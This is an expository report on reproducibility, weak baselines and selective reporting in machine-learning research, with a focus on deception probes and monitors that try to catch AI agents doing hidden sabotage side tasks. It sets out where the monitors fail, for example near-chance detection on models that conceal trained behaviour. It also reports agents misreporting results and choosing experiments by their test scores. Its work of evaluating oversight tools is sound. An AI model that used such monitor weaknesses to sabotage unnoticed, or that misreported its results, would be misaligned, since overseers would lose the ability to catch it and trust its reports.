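| Raff | One person writes new code for 255 papers | At least 75% of a paper's claims hold | 63.5% of papers |
| Gundersen and colleagues | A team spends up to 40 hours on each of 22 papers | At least some of the conclusions hold | 50% of papers |
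| Salunkhe and colleagues | Four agents attempt 100 papers | One number, fixed in advance, comes out within tolerance | 18% of runs |
| Lin and colleagues | An agent carries out 132 plans from ten ICML papers | A language model judges the number close enough | 14% of plans |
| Wang and colleagues | Five people attempt 1,463 results | The published number falls in the range expected from five reruns | 70.3% of results |

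The human results also help estimate how often an agent's failure to reproduce a result points to a real mismatch. Wang and colleagues gave four agents the papers' released code and the 1,029 results that people had matched. On average, the agents failed on about 243 of these, a false positive rate of 23.6% if a failure is treated as a warning about the paper. If an agent also failed on all 183 results that people had run but could not match, 43% of its 426 failures would point to a real mismatch. Claude Opus 5, the strongest of the four, failed on 10.8% of the matched results, so its figure would be 62% under the same assumption.

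Even a real mismatch may not be the authors' mistake, because a detail missing from the paper could lead all five people to run a slightly different experiment. Wang and colleagues used an agent to compare the papers with their code and recorded 238 contradictions, which affected 669 of the results. In one paper, the stated learning rate, which controls how fast a model changes in training, was a tenth of the one in the code.

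Different teams can also disagree about the same paper. In a 19-day event in 2026, 1,221 people used coding agents to check claims from 2,226 ICML papers, and independent teams reached conflicting results for 242 of the papers. *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* (Abid) also reports at least one verified claim for 51% of the papers and at least one falsified or contested claim for 23%.

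Successes also need checking. Two people reviewed 409 of the agents' attempts from released code in Wang and colleagues' study and found 33 invalid. In one case, an agent measured a training time of 32.5 seconds but reported a projection of 206 seconds as the measurement.

### What better materials change

Missing details are the easiest cause of failure to fix. Wang and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 work through each paper once and produce a package of repaired code, setup instructions, scripts for launching the experiments, and a guide to its choices. New agents that received the packages reproduced 92.6% of the 1,029 results, up from 76.4%. The weakest agent gained 23 points and the strongest gained 5.5, which suggests that the agents had differed mainly in how well they could fill in missing details. The packages cost about $140 per paper to make.

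One paper's code did not specify how to combine four distances into the reported figure. An agent added them and got 60, but according to the package, the paper used their average, 15.

This experiment included only results that people had already reproduced. It shows that better materials prevent false alarms about sound results, but it can't show how they affect tests of unsound ones. The packages also caused some failures and left others in place. In the first round of tests, 813 failures became successes, but 136 successes became failures.

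When a result can't be reproduced, a reader could easily blame the paper for a fault in its released code. In one case, the released code for a paper on image recognition gave all 10,000 validation images the same label. An agent using that code measured an error score of 8.898, where the paper had reported 2.303. After the repair, the score was 2.288, so the published number was apparently right.

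### The lie-detection probe

The lie detector that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025 had the reverse problem. Its code reproduced a number, but the paper was wrong about what that number meant. They trained a linear probe on activations from a model told to be honest in some cases and deceptive in others, and reported AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 across their test sets. They also reported that the probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers with the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat answers unrelated to deception.

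The probe gives a score to each token, which is a word or word fragment, and the score for an answer is the average over its tokens. Setting a threshold with a 1% FPR should take three steps:

1. Run the probe on a large set of harmless answers.
2. Average the token scores within each answer, so that each answer has one score.
3. Choose the threshold that 1% of the answers exceed.

Cooney and colleagues found that the released code left out the second step when it set the threshold. The code pooled the tokens from all the harmless answers, chose the value that 1% of the tokens exceeded, and then applied this token threshold to whole answers.

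The catch rate fell when Cooney and colleagues corrected this mistake, so the mistaken threshold must have been too low. This is unexpected, because averaging smooths out the occasional high-scoring token. Answers therefore usually have less extreme scores than tokens do, so a threshold based on tokens should be too strict and make the detector look worse. A likely reason the threshold was too low instead is that answers differ in length.

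Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 1,000 harmless answers. 980 of them have 200 tokens each, and every token scores below 0.3, with answer averages near 0.1. The other 20 have only five tokens each, and their averages are spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.8. The short answers contribute 100 of the 196,100 tokens, so they hardly affect the pooled threshold, which is a little under 0.3. All 20 short answers exceed it, so the real FPR is 2%. To flag only ten answers, the team would have to raise the threshold to 0.6. Any lie that scores between 0.3 and 0.6 counts as caught at the lower threshold but missed at the higher one.

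It matters which data each published figure describes:

| Figure | Test data | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999 | All of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' deception tests | None needed |
| 95% to 99% caught | The same tests | Meant to flag 1% of harmless chat answers |
| 96% caught | The role-playing test | As the released code sets it |
| 73.2% caught | The role-playing test | Corrected to flag 1% of harmless chat answers |

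On the role-playing test, the share of lies that the probe caught fell from 96% to 73.2%. The catch rates on the other tests are also in doubt if they came from the same code, but the 73.2% figure applies only to the role-playing test. This mistake does not affect the AUROCs, because they need no threshold.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues do not appear to have replied publicly, and Cooney and colleagues call the discrepancy an apparent one. But Cooney and colleagues matched the published figure when they copied the odd step, which is strong evidence that the discrepancy is real. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had also warned in the original paper that the catch rate was unstable and that a small change, such as reading a different layer of the model, could shift it a lot.

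In a study like RECLAIM, an agent that ran the released code and got 96% would have been counted as a success. Someone who followed Raff's rule and never looked at the original code could have found the lower figure, but not the reason for it. Finding the error took both a new implementation and a close reading of the released code. A lab that adopts a probe can avoid this kind of mistake by setting the threshold on its own harmless traffic and scoring that traffic exactly as the live system will.

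The corrected figure may still be irrelevant to the lab's decision, because it measures how often the probe catches lies in one role-playing test. The same probe performed close to chance on models trained to conceal a behaviour. A lab worried that a model is hiding a goal it acquired in training would therefore learn little from the 73.2% figure, even if every later team reproduced it.

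## Comparison with weak baselines

A lab can reproduce a detector's catch rate exactly and still be wrong to adopt it, because a simpler or cheaper method might have worked as well. Papers therefore compare the new detector with a baseline, meaning an existing or simple method. But the people who invented the new detector usually also choose and run the baseline.

### What makes a comparison fair

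The table below gives invented catch rates for two detectors, each run at three settings with a 1% FPR.

| Setting | Old detector | New detector |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 62% | 61% |
| Second | 70% | 66% |
| Third | 74% | 73% |

A team that has worked on the new detector for months will have tried all three settings for it. If the team runs the old detector only once, at its default setting, it will report 73% for the new detector and 62% for the old one, a gain of 11 points. With equal tuning, the old detector scores one point higher than the new one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a strong baseline as one tuned with at least as much care and computing power as the new method.

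Kramár and colleagues ran into this problem with one of their own baselines. On a set of public datasets, their linear probe got a median AUROC of 0.814, and their attention probe, a larger design that learns which words to weigh most, got 0.975. An earlier team had got 0.944 from logistic regression, also a linear method. Kramár and colleagues blamed their training settings, which they had tuned for much larger probes, for the linear probe's lower score, and used the earlier team's figure as the baseline instead. That cut the attention probe's apparent gain from 0.161 to 0.031.

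The same settings may have hurt the linear probe in their cyberattack test, but the probe would probably have done badly even with tuning. It missed 99% of the attacks in very long prompts, where averaging over so much harmless text dilutes the signal from a short harmful request.

Besides equal tuning, a fair comparison needs both methods to have the same labelled data and the same information about each case. The comparison should use the same false positive rate for both and state the cost of each. The baseline should be the best simple method available. For a detector of made-up answers, that could be as crude as measuring the length of the answer.

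Some of these conditions depend on what the comparison is for. A lab deciding which monitor to run should give each one everything it would have in use, even if one reads activations and the other reads text. A researcher who wants to know whether activations contain extra information must hold everything else fixed. Monitors also rarely use the same amount of compute, so *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), which compares probes with monitors that read the visible history, reports compute separately.

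### A review of 76 claims in physics

Engineers predict how air or water will flow by solving partial differential equations, which describe how quantities such as pressure change across space and time. Standard solvers divide space into a grid and compute an approximate answer. A finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer to solve. Many researchers have trained neural networks to produce the answer faster.

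McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, tried to find every article up to April 2023 that used machine learning on such fluid equations and compared its speed with a standard solver's. They found 82. Four reported machine learning did worse, two reported similar or varied results, and 76 claimed it did better. McGreivy and Hakim checked the main claim in each of these 76 against two rules.

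McGreivy and Hakim's first rule is to compare methods at equal accuracy or equal running time. Without this rule, a researcher could make a solver look many times faster than itself by running it on a coarse grid and then on a fine one. The most cited article in the review claimed a speedup of up to 1,000 times, but it compared its network with a standard solver that was much more accurate. When McGreivy and Hakim ran a standard method on a grid coarse enough to match the network's accuracy, the speedup fell to seven times. Even then, the network ran on a graphics processor and the standard method on a laptop.

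The second rule is to compare with an efficient standard method. Another well-known article claimed a speedup of 40 to 80 times at equal accuracy, which satisfied the first rule, but its baseline was slow for that problem. A different standard method ran over 80 times faster than the baseline and slightly faster than the network. The same researchers later reached a similar result.

Of the 76 articles, 60 (79%) broke at least one rule, two may have done so, and 14 made a fair comparison. McGreivy and Hakim then reran the results of ten articles against stronger baselines. In nine cases the stronger baseline was at least 100 times faster than the original one, and in seven it beat the machine-learning method. Six of the ten came out as follows:

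| Problem | Published claim for machine learning | Against a stronger baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional flow, first article | 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| Two-dimensional flow, second article | 80 times faster | Slightly slower |
| One-dimensional advection | 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
| One-dimensional Burgers' equation, first article | 1,000 times faster | 10 times slower |
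| One-dimensional Burgers' equation, second article | 22–75 times faster | 4–10 times slower |
| Two-dimensional Poisson equation | 12 times faster | 35–500 times slower |

The seven reversals out of ten are not an estimate for the whole field, because McGreivy and Hakim mostly picked highly cited articles on simple one- and two-dimensional problems. The 79% is more reliable, although it depends on two people's judgement. McGreivy and Hakim gave articles the benefit of the doubt and wrote to their authors. They received fifteen replies, covering 23 articles. Six replies disagreed with the verdict, and McGreivy and Hakim changed six entries.

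They also found that the more impressive a claim was, the more likely it was to rest on a weak baseline. Among the 14 articles with fair comparisons, the largest headline speedup was four to five times. Several of the 60 with unfair comparisons claimed 1,000 times or more, and one claimed a million. This is partly because a speedup is the baseline's time divided by the new method's time, so a slow baseline inflates it. A reader who selects the most striking results will therefore select many that rest on weak baselines.

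The problem extends beyond fluids. In *How the Classical Baseline Shapes Machine-Learning Speed Claims in Topology Optimization*, Yang and Wang (2026) tested a network that designs stiff structures. Its published timings implied a speedup of 134 times. The speedup fell to 79 times on a single workstation, 19 times against a faster version of the same standard algorithm, and 3.5 times when the standard algorithm could stop as soon as its design was as stiff as the network's. The last figure is the standard algorithm's best case, because Yang and Wang chose the stopping point after the runs. They also reran six other methods with public code. Two kept their advantage, one kept a smaller advantage, one fell behind its baseline, and two could not be compared.

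Most detectors are classifiers, so evidence about prediction tasks is more relevant to them. Ellington (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, had a language model build simple baselines for 36 such tasks from studies in *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*-family journals. In 12 of them, the typical simple baseline matched or beat the published deep-learning model. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) reports that 67.1% of the papers it covers gave at least one competing method a significantly worse score than an earlier paper had. Papers that compare against many methods can meet this criterion easily, because underrating one is enough.

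### What carries over to detectors

Both rules apply easily to AI detectors. A detector can miss less by raising more false alarms, much as a solver can gain accuracy by taking more time, so two detectors' catch rates are comparable only at the same FPR. The best simple detector a lab could set up today takes the place of the efficient standard method as the baseline.

McGreivy and Hakim also recommend three things that they did not require for a fair comparison: caution when comparing a specialised network with general-purpose software, a reason for the choice of hardware, and the number of uses needed to repay the cost of training data and training. The last is useful for probes. If C is the cost of data and training, t is what the baseline costs per case, and the new method is s times cheaper to run, the break-even number of cases is

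N = C ÷ (t × (1 − 1/s))

Suppose a probe costs $50,000 to build, and a judge costs one cent per transcript, 10,000 times as much as running the probe. The probe pays for itself after about five million transcripts. A large developer might process that many in days, but a small one might never do so.

The 79% figure for fluid solvers does not carry over to detectors. Fluid solvers have been refined for decades, so a newcomer can easily miss the best one. Detectors are newer, and their main rival is a general-purpose language model that improves every few months, so a detector paper can use the best judge available and still have a weak baseline a year later. Weak baselines also distort results to different degrees in the two fields. A detector's claimed cost advantage, like a solver's speedup, has no upper limit, but catch rates cannot exceed 100%, so no baseline can make a detector look 1,000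 times better at catching lies.

### Google's probes for Gemini

The serious alternative to a probe is usually a prompted judge that reads the same conversation. Kramár and colleagues compared their cyberattack probes with three Gemini 2.5 models used as judges. Their main results weight false alarms against missed attacks at 10 to 1, but they also published results from an earlier 50-to-1 weighting.

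| Detector | Weighted error, 10 to 1 | Weighted error, 50 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04% | 1.32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.21% | 0.94% |
| Selected probe | 2.64% | 0.88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 3.71% | 1.78% |

The probe trails Flash and Pro in the first column and leads both in the second. The judges answered only yes or no, so their answers stayed the same when the weights changed. The probe gave a score, so the researchers could set a new threshold for each weighting. If a judge had rated each prompt from 0 to 10, they could have adjusted its threshold too, at least a little. They dropped the 50-to-1 weighting because it led to very high miss rates.

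The accuracy of the probe and the two larger judges can reasonably be called comparable, because the margins of uncertainty are wide. Their costs differ by a factor of more than 10,000, which is far too much for noise or tuning to explain. Kramár et al. also made a reasonable effort to find a good prompt for the judges. They started with one supplied by colleagues and wrote eight others, none of which reduced both misses and false alarms.

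The probe was trained on 3,175 labelled prompts, while the judges were given written instructions, so the comparison doesn't show how well a language model trained on the same examples would have done. Google has also released much stronger models since Gemini 2.5.

For a lab that can afford some language-model calls, the combination of probe and Flash is the more useful baseline. It had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The researchers plotted these results by trying many thresholds on the test data, which may make the combination look slightly better than it is.

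A prompted judge can also be a weak baseline. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) describes a probe that predicts when a language model's answers to physics problems are sensitive to shortcuts. The probe had an AUROC of about 0.76, while a prompted judge had 0.48, which is no better than guessing. But a simple predictor fitted to the model's entropy, a measure of uncertainty in its answer, reached 0.727. The difference between this predictor and the probe could easily be due to chance, and at a 10% false positive rate the entropy predictor missed fewer cases than the probe. With the judge as the only baseline, the reported gain would have been 0.28.

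### *Telling FIBS*

The strongest recent case for probes is *Telling FIBS* (2026), from FAR.AI. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues assembled 163,016 transcripts, half of them containing a statement that contradicts information the model has. They trained four probe designs on these transcripts, then tested whether the probes could catch sabotage by AI agents.

The agents ran on three large open-weight models: Qwen3.5-397B, Nemotron-3 Ultra and Kimi K3. In the first test, SHADE-Arena, each agent completed 700 runs across 14 scenarios. Every run gave the agent an ordinary job, such as paying back friends after a holiday, and half of the runs added secret instructions for a side task, such as sending money to another account. The second test, BashArena, had 3,140 runs per agent on computer administration jobs.

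After each step, the researchers added a question to the transcript, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They ran the probe once with "Yes" filled in as the agent's reply and once with "No", and used the difference between the two results as the score. The text monitors were language models that read the transcript up to that step and rated it from 0 to 100. Once an agent had started its side task, every later step counted as sabotage.

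The best probe on Qwen3.5-397B, EFC, combines activations from six of the model's layers. At a 1% false positive rate (FPR), it caught 73.0% of the sabotage steps in SHADE-Arena. Across the two tests, it caught 25 to 28 percentage points more than Kimi K3 did as a text monitor. The AUROCs in SHADE-Arena were much closer, at 98.7% for the strongest probe and 97.7% for the strongest text monitor. Nearly all of the probe's advantage was in the low-FPR range where a monitor has to run.

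The results on BashArena, also at a 1% FPR, were:

| Agent | EFC probe | Claude Haiku 5.5 as monitor | Agent's own model as monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 73% | 35% | 42% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 66% | 51% | No usable threshold |
| Kimi K3 | 92% | 48% | 76% |

Nemotron-3 Ultra had no usable threshold because it gave the maximum score to 1.03% of the harmless steps, just over the false-positive limit. A lab can learn little from that failure about how well the model recognises sabotage. Asking the model for finer scores might have produced a usable threshold.

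The margins were less consistent in SHADE-Arena. On Nemotron-3 Ultra, EFC caught 29.1% of the sabotage steps, while the simplest of the four probes caught 45.6%. On Kimi K3, GPT-6.1 Sol, used as a text monitor, caught 65.1% and the best probe caught 64.5%. A lab would have to choose a probe design before seeing such results, so the best result of four slightly overstates how well a probe would do in practice.

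Several choices favoured the probes. Hollinsworth and colleagues withheld the agent's reasoning from the text monitors because future models may not reason in readable text. But reasoning often reveals a plan, so a lab whose agents reason in readable text today can use a stronger monitor. For Kimi K3, the text that produced the probe's activations still included the reasoning. The monitors also did not receive the secret instructions, which were probably still in the agent's context when the probe took its reading. If so, the probe had indirect access to them.

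Refusals also put the commercial monitors at a disadvantage. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to assess 3,434 of the 21,720 steps from Qwen3.5-397B because of its provider's safety filter, and the researchers counted each refusal as the highest possible suspicion. Since Opus refused about 5% of the harmless steps, it could not reach a false positive rate as low as 1%. An outside lab would face the same refusals, but Opus's own developer could presumably turn the filter off.

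The researchers also chose the question for BashArena after comparing three on the test transcripts. The one they chose, "Did you take actions towards a hidden side task?", raised the probes' AUROC on Qwen3.5-397B by 0.03 to 0.06 over the question they used in SHADE-Arena. EFC beat Claude Haiku 5.5 on that model by 0.004, so it would probably have had the lower AUROC with the SHADE-Arena question. This is also true for Nemotron-3 Ultra but not for Kimi K3, where EFC did well with every question.

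The probes were also trained on about 153,000 labelled transcripts, and the text monitors on none. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) measured how much training alone can contribute. Their monitors had to tell whether a hint from the user had changed a model's answer. Four models that were prompted to do this, without training on the task, had AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.80. Trained monitors that read the model's original computations reached 0.96 to 0.98. Other monitors were trained on replays of the same conversations in a slightly different format, which removed the original computations but kept the text, and the best of these reached 0.95 to 0.97.

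So in that experiment, nearly all of the gap between the trained monitor and the prompted one came from training. Access to the original computations added at most 0.014. The models were much smaller than those in *Telling FIBS* and the task was simpler, so training could account for a different share of the gap in sabotage detection. Using a language model trained on the FIBS transcripts as a baseline would show whether the probes do better because they read activations or because they were trained on 153,000 examples.

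Cooney and colleagues had found that probes performed close to chance on models that deny a behaviour they acquired in training. Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested their own probe on seven of these models and one they had trained themselves. On five of the eight, it separated true from false denials with an AUROC of 90.4% to 99.7%. A simpler method did about as well, so this result may not reflect a large advance in probes. They asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it assigned to admitting and denying a lie. This method had a median AUROC of 91.3%, against 90.8% for the probe. It needs no training data, so a lab with access to those probabilities should try it first.

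The main result still gives a lab good reason to prefer one of these probes to a prompted Kimi K3 if it wants to monitor an open-weight agent cheaply and without relying on the agent's reasoning. There is much weaker evidence that probes beat the best text monitor a large developer could build.

### Better than the alternative, or good enough

Detector papers often don't separate the claim that a detector is better than the alternative from the claim that it is good enough to rely on. A weak baseline undermines only the first claim. For example, EFC caught 73% of the sabotage steps in SHADE-Arena. If a properly trained text monitor caught 80%, EFC would no longer be the best choice, but its own catch rate would still be 73%. A lab that finds a weak baseline in a paper should lower its estimate of the detector's gain over the alternative, but not of its catch rate, unless it has another reason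 to doubt that rate.

Other flaws affect the absolute rates more than the comparison. Hollinsworth and colleagues set every detector's threshold on the same harmless steps they used to measure the false positive rate. They did this for both probes and text monitors, so the comparison is still roughly fair, but the absolute rates are probably slightly too favorable.

A detector can also win a fair comparison and still not be good enough. In the Gemini tests, Flash had the lowest error of any single detector under the main weighting, but it missed 21% of the attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. The selected probe missed 42%. In SHADE-Arena, the 1% FPR is per step, and runs of Qwen3.5-397B averaged 31 steps, so the share of harmless runs with a false alarm could be well above 1%. But a lab may need only one alarm to stop a run, so the share of sabotage runs caught could also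 be higher than 73%.

A lab choosing between two monitors can therefore use a comparison of them even if it doubts the absolute figure for each. But to argue that its agents could not sabotage its work unnoticed, the lab would need the monitor's miss rate, measured on runs like its own.

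## Selective reporting and the incentives behind it

A detector paper includes only the comparisons its authors chose to publish. Selective reporting means choosing which results, metrics or comparisons to report after seeing how they came out. It doesn't require dishonesty. A researcher who tries six versions of a probe and writes up the best one may sincerely believe in it, but the probe's published catch rate will probably be too high.

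### What each actor gains

Researchers need publications, and a detector that beats earlier ones is easier to publish than one that doesn't. According to *Reproducibility* (2025), a paper on AI governance, AI researchers seldom publish negative results because reviewers often reject them, other researchers rarely cite them, funders prefer positive outcomes, and writing them up takes time away from other work. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) cites a study which found that researchers running government-funded social science experiments never wrote up about two-thirds of their null results, meaning those that showed no effect.

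Reviewers want a clear gain over existing methods. *Evaluating the Impact of Reviewer Guideline Design on LLM-Based Automated Peer Review* (2026) includes a checklist of typical reviewer behaviour, in which common grounds for rejection include a poor comparison with the state of the art and a contribution that seems too marginal. Asking for the comparison is sensible, but a careful study that finds a new detector no better than an old one will look marginal. *LazyReview A Dataset for Uncovering Lazy Thinking in NLP Peer Reviews* (Purkayastha, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes guidelines under which reviewers should not dismiss work as "not novel" or "not surprising" without support. Such shortcuts, which also include unjustified demands for more experiments, still made up 24.3% of the review problems that authors reported at a leading language-processing conference in 2023.

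Reviewers also have little time. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*, note that NeurIPS received over 27,000 submissions that year and that finding a deep flaw usually takes longer than the few weeks a reviewer has. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, use a mathematical model to show how this shortage of time could get worse. If reviewers rely on superficial signs of quality, authors gain by producing more papers with those signs, which leaves reviewers even less time for careful checks. The model's numbers are illustrative, so it shows only that this cycle is possible.

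Companies that sell detectors have an incentive to advertise high accuracy. A company can test its detector on many kinds of text and advertise the best result, and few customers have the labelled data to check it. The US Federal Trade Commission has acted against one vendor, Workado, over the accuracy it advertised. A vendor's claims can still be true, and Pangram did very well in Jabarian and Imas's independent test.

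AI labs publish safeguard figures for models they want to release, so they benefit from figures that make the safeguards look adequate. A lab also suffers if its monitor fails, so its engineers have good reason to want accurate figures for their own use. A lab therefore has the strongest incentive to select favorable results when it chooses which figures to publish.

There is direct evidence that labs disclose results selectively, although it concerns chatbots rather than detectors. Chatbot Arena is a public website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that the site let a few companies test many private versions of a model and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

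### Results that nobody publishes

Positive results are more likely to be submitted and published, and this publication bias can make a worse detector look like an improvement even if every team runs only one test. Suppose many teams test detectors that are truly two points less accurate than the baseline, and each comparison has a standard error of two points. About 16% of the teams will measure a gain by luck. If only those teams publish, their papers will report an average gain of about one point. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the general result for this case, that measurements selected this way are too high by about 1.53 standard errors on average.

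The clearest evidence of publication bias comes from psychology. A journal decides whether to publish a registered report after reviewers assess the study's plan but before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports with 152 randomly chosen ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

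Scheel and colleagues consider it plausible that registered reports have a smaller share of positive results than ordinary papers because of less publication bias, fewer false positives, or both. Publication bias would have to be extreme to explain the gap alone. If 44% of ordinary studies had positive results, as in registered reports, and all of those were published, only about one in 30 negative results could have been published. Some ordinary papers probably reached a positive result through flexible analysis, and researchers may choose registered reports for hypotheses they are less sure about.

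The evidence from machine learning is less direct. Only four of the 82 articles in McGreivy and Hakim's review reported that machine learning did worse than a standard solver, but nobody knows how many unpublished attempts failed. *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science* (Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha, 2024) compared sample sizes with published accuracies for models that identify brain disorders, such as Alzheimer's disease, from scans or speech. Studies with fewer participants tended to report higher accuracy, although more data should improve a model or at worst make no difference.

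Saidi and colleagues attribute the pattern to publication bias and overfitting, in which a model or its developers adapt to accidental features of the data. Both distort small studies more than large ones. A classifier with a true accuracy of 80% has about a 19% chance of scoring above 85% on 50 test cases, and almost no chance on 1,000. If journals require scores above 85%, the small studies of this classifier that get published will be those that overestimated its accuracy by chance.

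A medical review, *Prediction models for prolonged air leak after pulmonary surgery*, found the same pattern. The four models with an AUROC above 0.90 came from studies of 82 to 539 patients, while two studies of 6,236 and 30,926 patients reported 0.68 and 0.71. Tests of AI detectors can be just as small. The *AgentDecept* probe with the AUROC of 0.979 was tested on only 37 deceptive runs.

### Choosing the metric or the data afterwards

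Researchers who publish every study they start can still choose which numbers to emphasise. An abstract could truthfully describe the *AgentDecept* probe by its high AUROC or by its low catch rate at the strictest threshold, and the two descriptions would give readers opposite impressions.

White, Parsons and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models*, looked for signs of selective reporting in 306,888 AUROC values from the abstracts of medical papers. They found too many values just above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and too few just below. Medical researchers often use these thresholds for labels such as "good" and "excellent". The pattern was similar in *PLOS ONE*, a journal that welcomes negative results. This suggests that it comes from choices researchers make before they submit, such as trying several models or dropping difficult cases. A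 journal can't prevent those choices just by being willing to publish low scores.

The choice of test data can matter even more. In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) ran 13 forecasting methods on 13 datasets. Six of the methods ranked first on at least one of the 715 possible sets of four datasets, and ten ranked in the top three on at least one. Papers in this field typically use three to six datasets. The study did not measure how many researchers select datasets to favor a method. It did find that with six datasets instead of three, the risk of naming the wrong method as best fell by about 40%.

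Hollinsworth and colleagues disclosed that they had used the test transcripts to choose their BashArena question, so readers can take that into account.

AI systems that do research can also favour convenient data. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025), two open-source systems each had to choose four of 20 invented datasets for testing a new method. Agent Laboratory mostly chose the first four on the list. The AI Scientist v2 made 18% of its choices from the easiest group when given no earlier results, and 47% when given the best previous score on each dataset. Both systems made arbitrary choices of metric, but neither deliberately chose a flattering one.

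### Picking the best of many

The inflation from picking a winner can be calculated. Suppose 20 detectors all have a true accuracy of 80%, and each is tested on 400 cases, with errors independent of the others'. The standard error of each score is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 400), or two percentage points, so the 20 scores will scatter around 80% in roughly a bell curve. The highest of 20 random draws from a bell curve lies, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the middle. The expected best score is therefore

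80% + 1.87 × 2 points ≈ 83.7%

Anyone who reads only about the winner will expect it to make errors on 16.3% of cases, when the true figure is 20%. The same calculation gives these approximate best scores for other numbers of detectors and cases:

| Equally good detectors | Best score on 400 cases | Best score on 1,600 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.1% | 80.6% |
| 5 | 82.3% | 81.2% |
| 20 | 83.7% | 81.9% |
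| 100 | 85.0% | 82.5% |

Testing on four times as many cases halves the inflation. With 400 cases, trying 100 detectors instead of 20 adds only a little over one percentage point, so even a modest search produces much of the inflation.

Real detectors differ in quality, so part of the top scorer's lead is usually real. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* gives the expected overstatement as (1 − h²) × σ × κ, plus a term that is zero on a fresh selection set. Here σ is the spread of the measured scores, κ is the 1.87 from the example, and h² is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences. If the true accuracies of the 20 detectors also had a standard deviation of two points, the best score would be about 85.3%, and half of its 5.3-point lead over the average would be luck.

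Detectors tested on the same cases tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the inflation in the best score. An easy set of cases raises every detector's score and has little effect on which one scores highest. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent. That implies a correlation of about 0.6. With the same correlation, the inflation in the 20-detector example is multiplied by √(1 − 0.6), and the expected best score falls from 83.7% to 82.4%.

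In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated how much the top score was inflated on each of 14 AI benchmarks. The inflation ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points and was highest on a benchmark of only 50 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, the two leaders scored 79.2%, which was probably about 0.9 points too high. Xu and colleagues could not clearly distinguish the top 13 systems there. Thirteen equally good systems with independent errors would have produced an inflation of about three points, so shared mistakes and real differences between the systems seem to have prevented most of that inflation. Even so, seven of the 13 new records set in 2025 beat the previous record by less than 0.9 points.

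Chatbot Arena offers less of this protection, because different voters judge different versions of a model on different questions. The best of 27 equally good versions would score about two standard errors too high if the company could keep the votes it used to pick that version.

A fresh test set removes this inflation. If the team retests the winner, which scored 83.7%, on 400 new cases, its expected score is 80%, because luck on the first set doesn't carry over. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which studies the same problem in randomised experiments, finds that using separate data to choose and to measure brings the bias close to zero but leaves fewer cases for each. The new set works only once, because the inflation returns if the team tests all 20 detectors on it and again reports the highest score.

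Luo and colleagues tested whether the two AI research systems maintain this separation. Each system had to choose the most promising of five finished experiments, which the researchers had ranked by results on the training and tuning data. At first the test scores followed the same ranking. The researchers then reversed the scores, so that the top-ranked experiment had the worst one. A system that ignored test scores would have made the same choices both times.

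| Choice, in 200 trials | Original test scores | Reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory chose the top-ranked experiment | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory chose the bottom-ranked experiment | 1% | 10% |
| The AI Scientist v2 chose the top-ranked experiment | 82% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist v2 chose the bottom-ranked experiment | 0% | 49% |

Both systems date from 2025, and current agents may choose differently. But the cause was that the part of each system that chose between experiments had access to the test scores. Human researchers usually have access too, and an agent can try far more versions in a day than a person.

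### Why readers cannot simply correct for it

Some selective reporting leaves visible traces, such as the excess of AUROC values just above 0.8. *When is p-hacking detectable?* (Faridani, 2026) proves that other forms leave none. The paper comes from economics and concerns t-statistics, which are estimates divided by their standard errors.

One of his examples also applies to detectors. Suppose many teams each measure how much a new detector improves on an old one, in units of the standard error. The true gains follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. Each team runs two independent tests and reports the larger result. Every published number is then the true gain plus the larger of two random errors, which are also drawn from a bell curve.

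In another hypothetical field, every team runs one test and reports the result honestly, but the true gains happen to be distributed like the larger of two draws. Every published number is again the sum of one draw and the larger of two others. The published numbers would have the same distribution in both fields, so no statistical test of them could distinguish the fields, even though the average true gain is zero in the first and 0.56 standard errors in the second.

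The effect of selective reporting on published results depends on how the results were selected. If the teams ran a second test only when the first fell short of some threshold, the published results would show a jump at that threshold. Faridani's own test found signs of distortion in leading economics journals and none in a large database of medical trials. Because of his proof, the lack of such signs can't rule out selective reporting in the trials. Selective reporting is even harder to check for when a detector paper gives only a catch rate, without a standard error.

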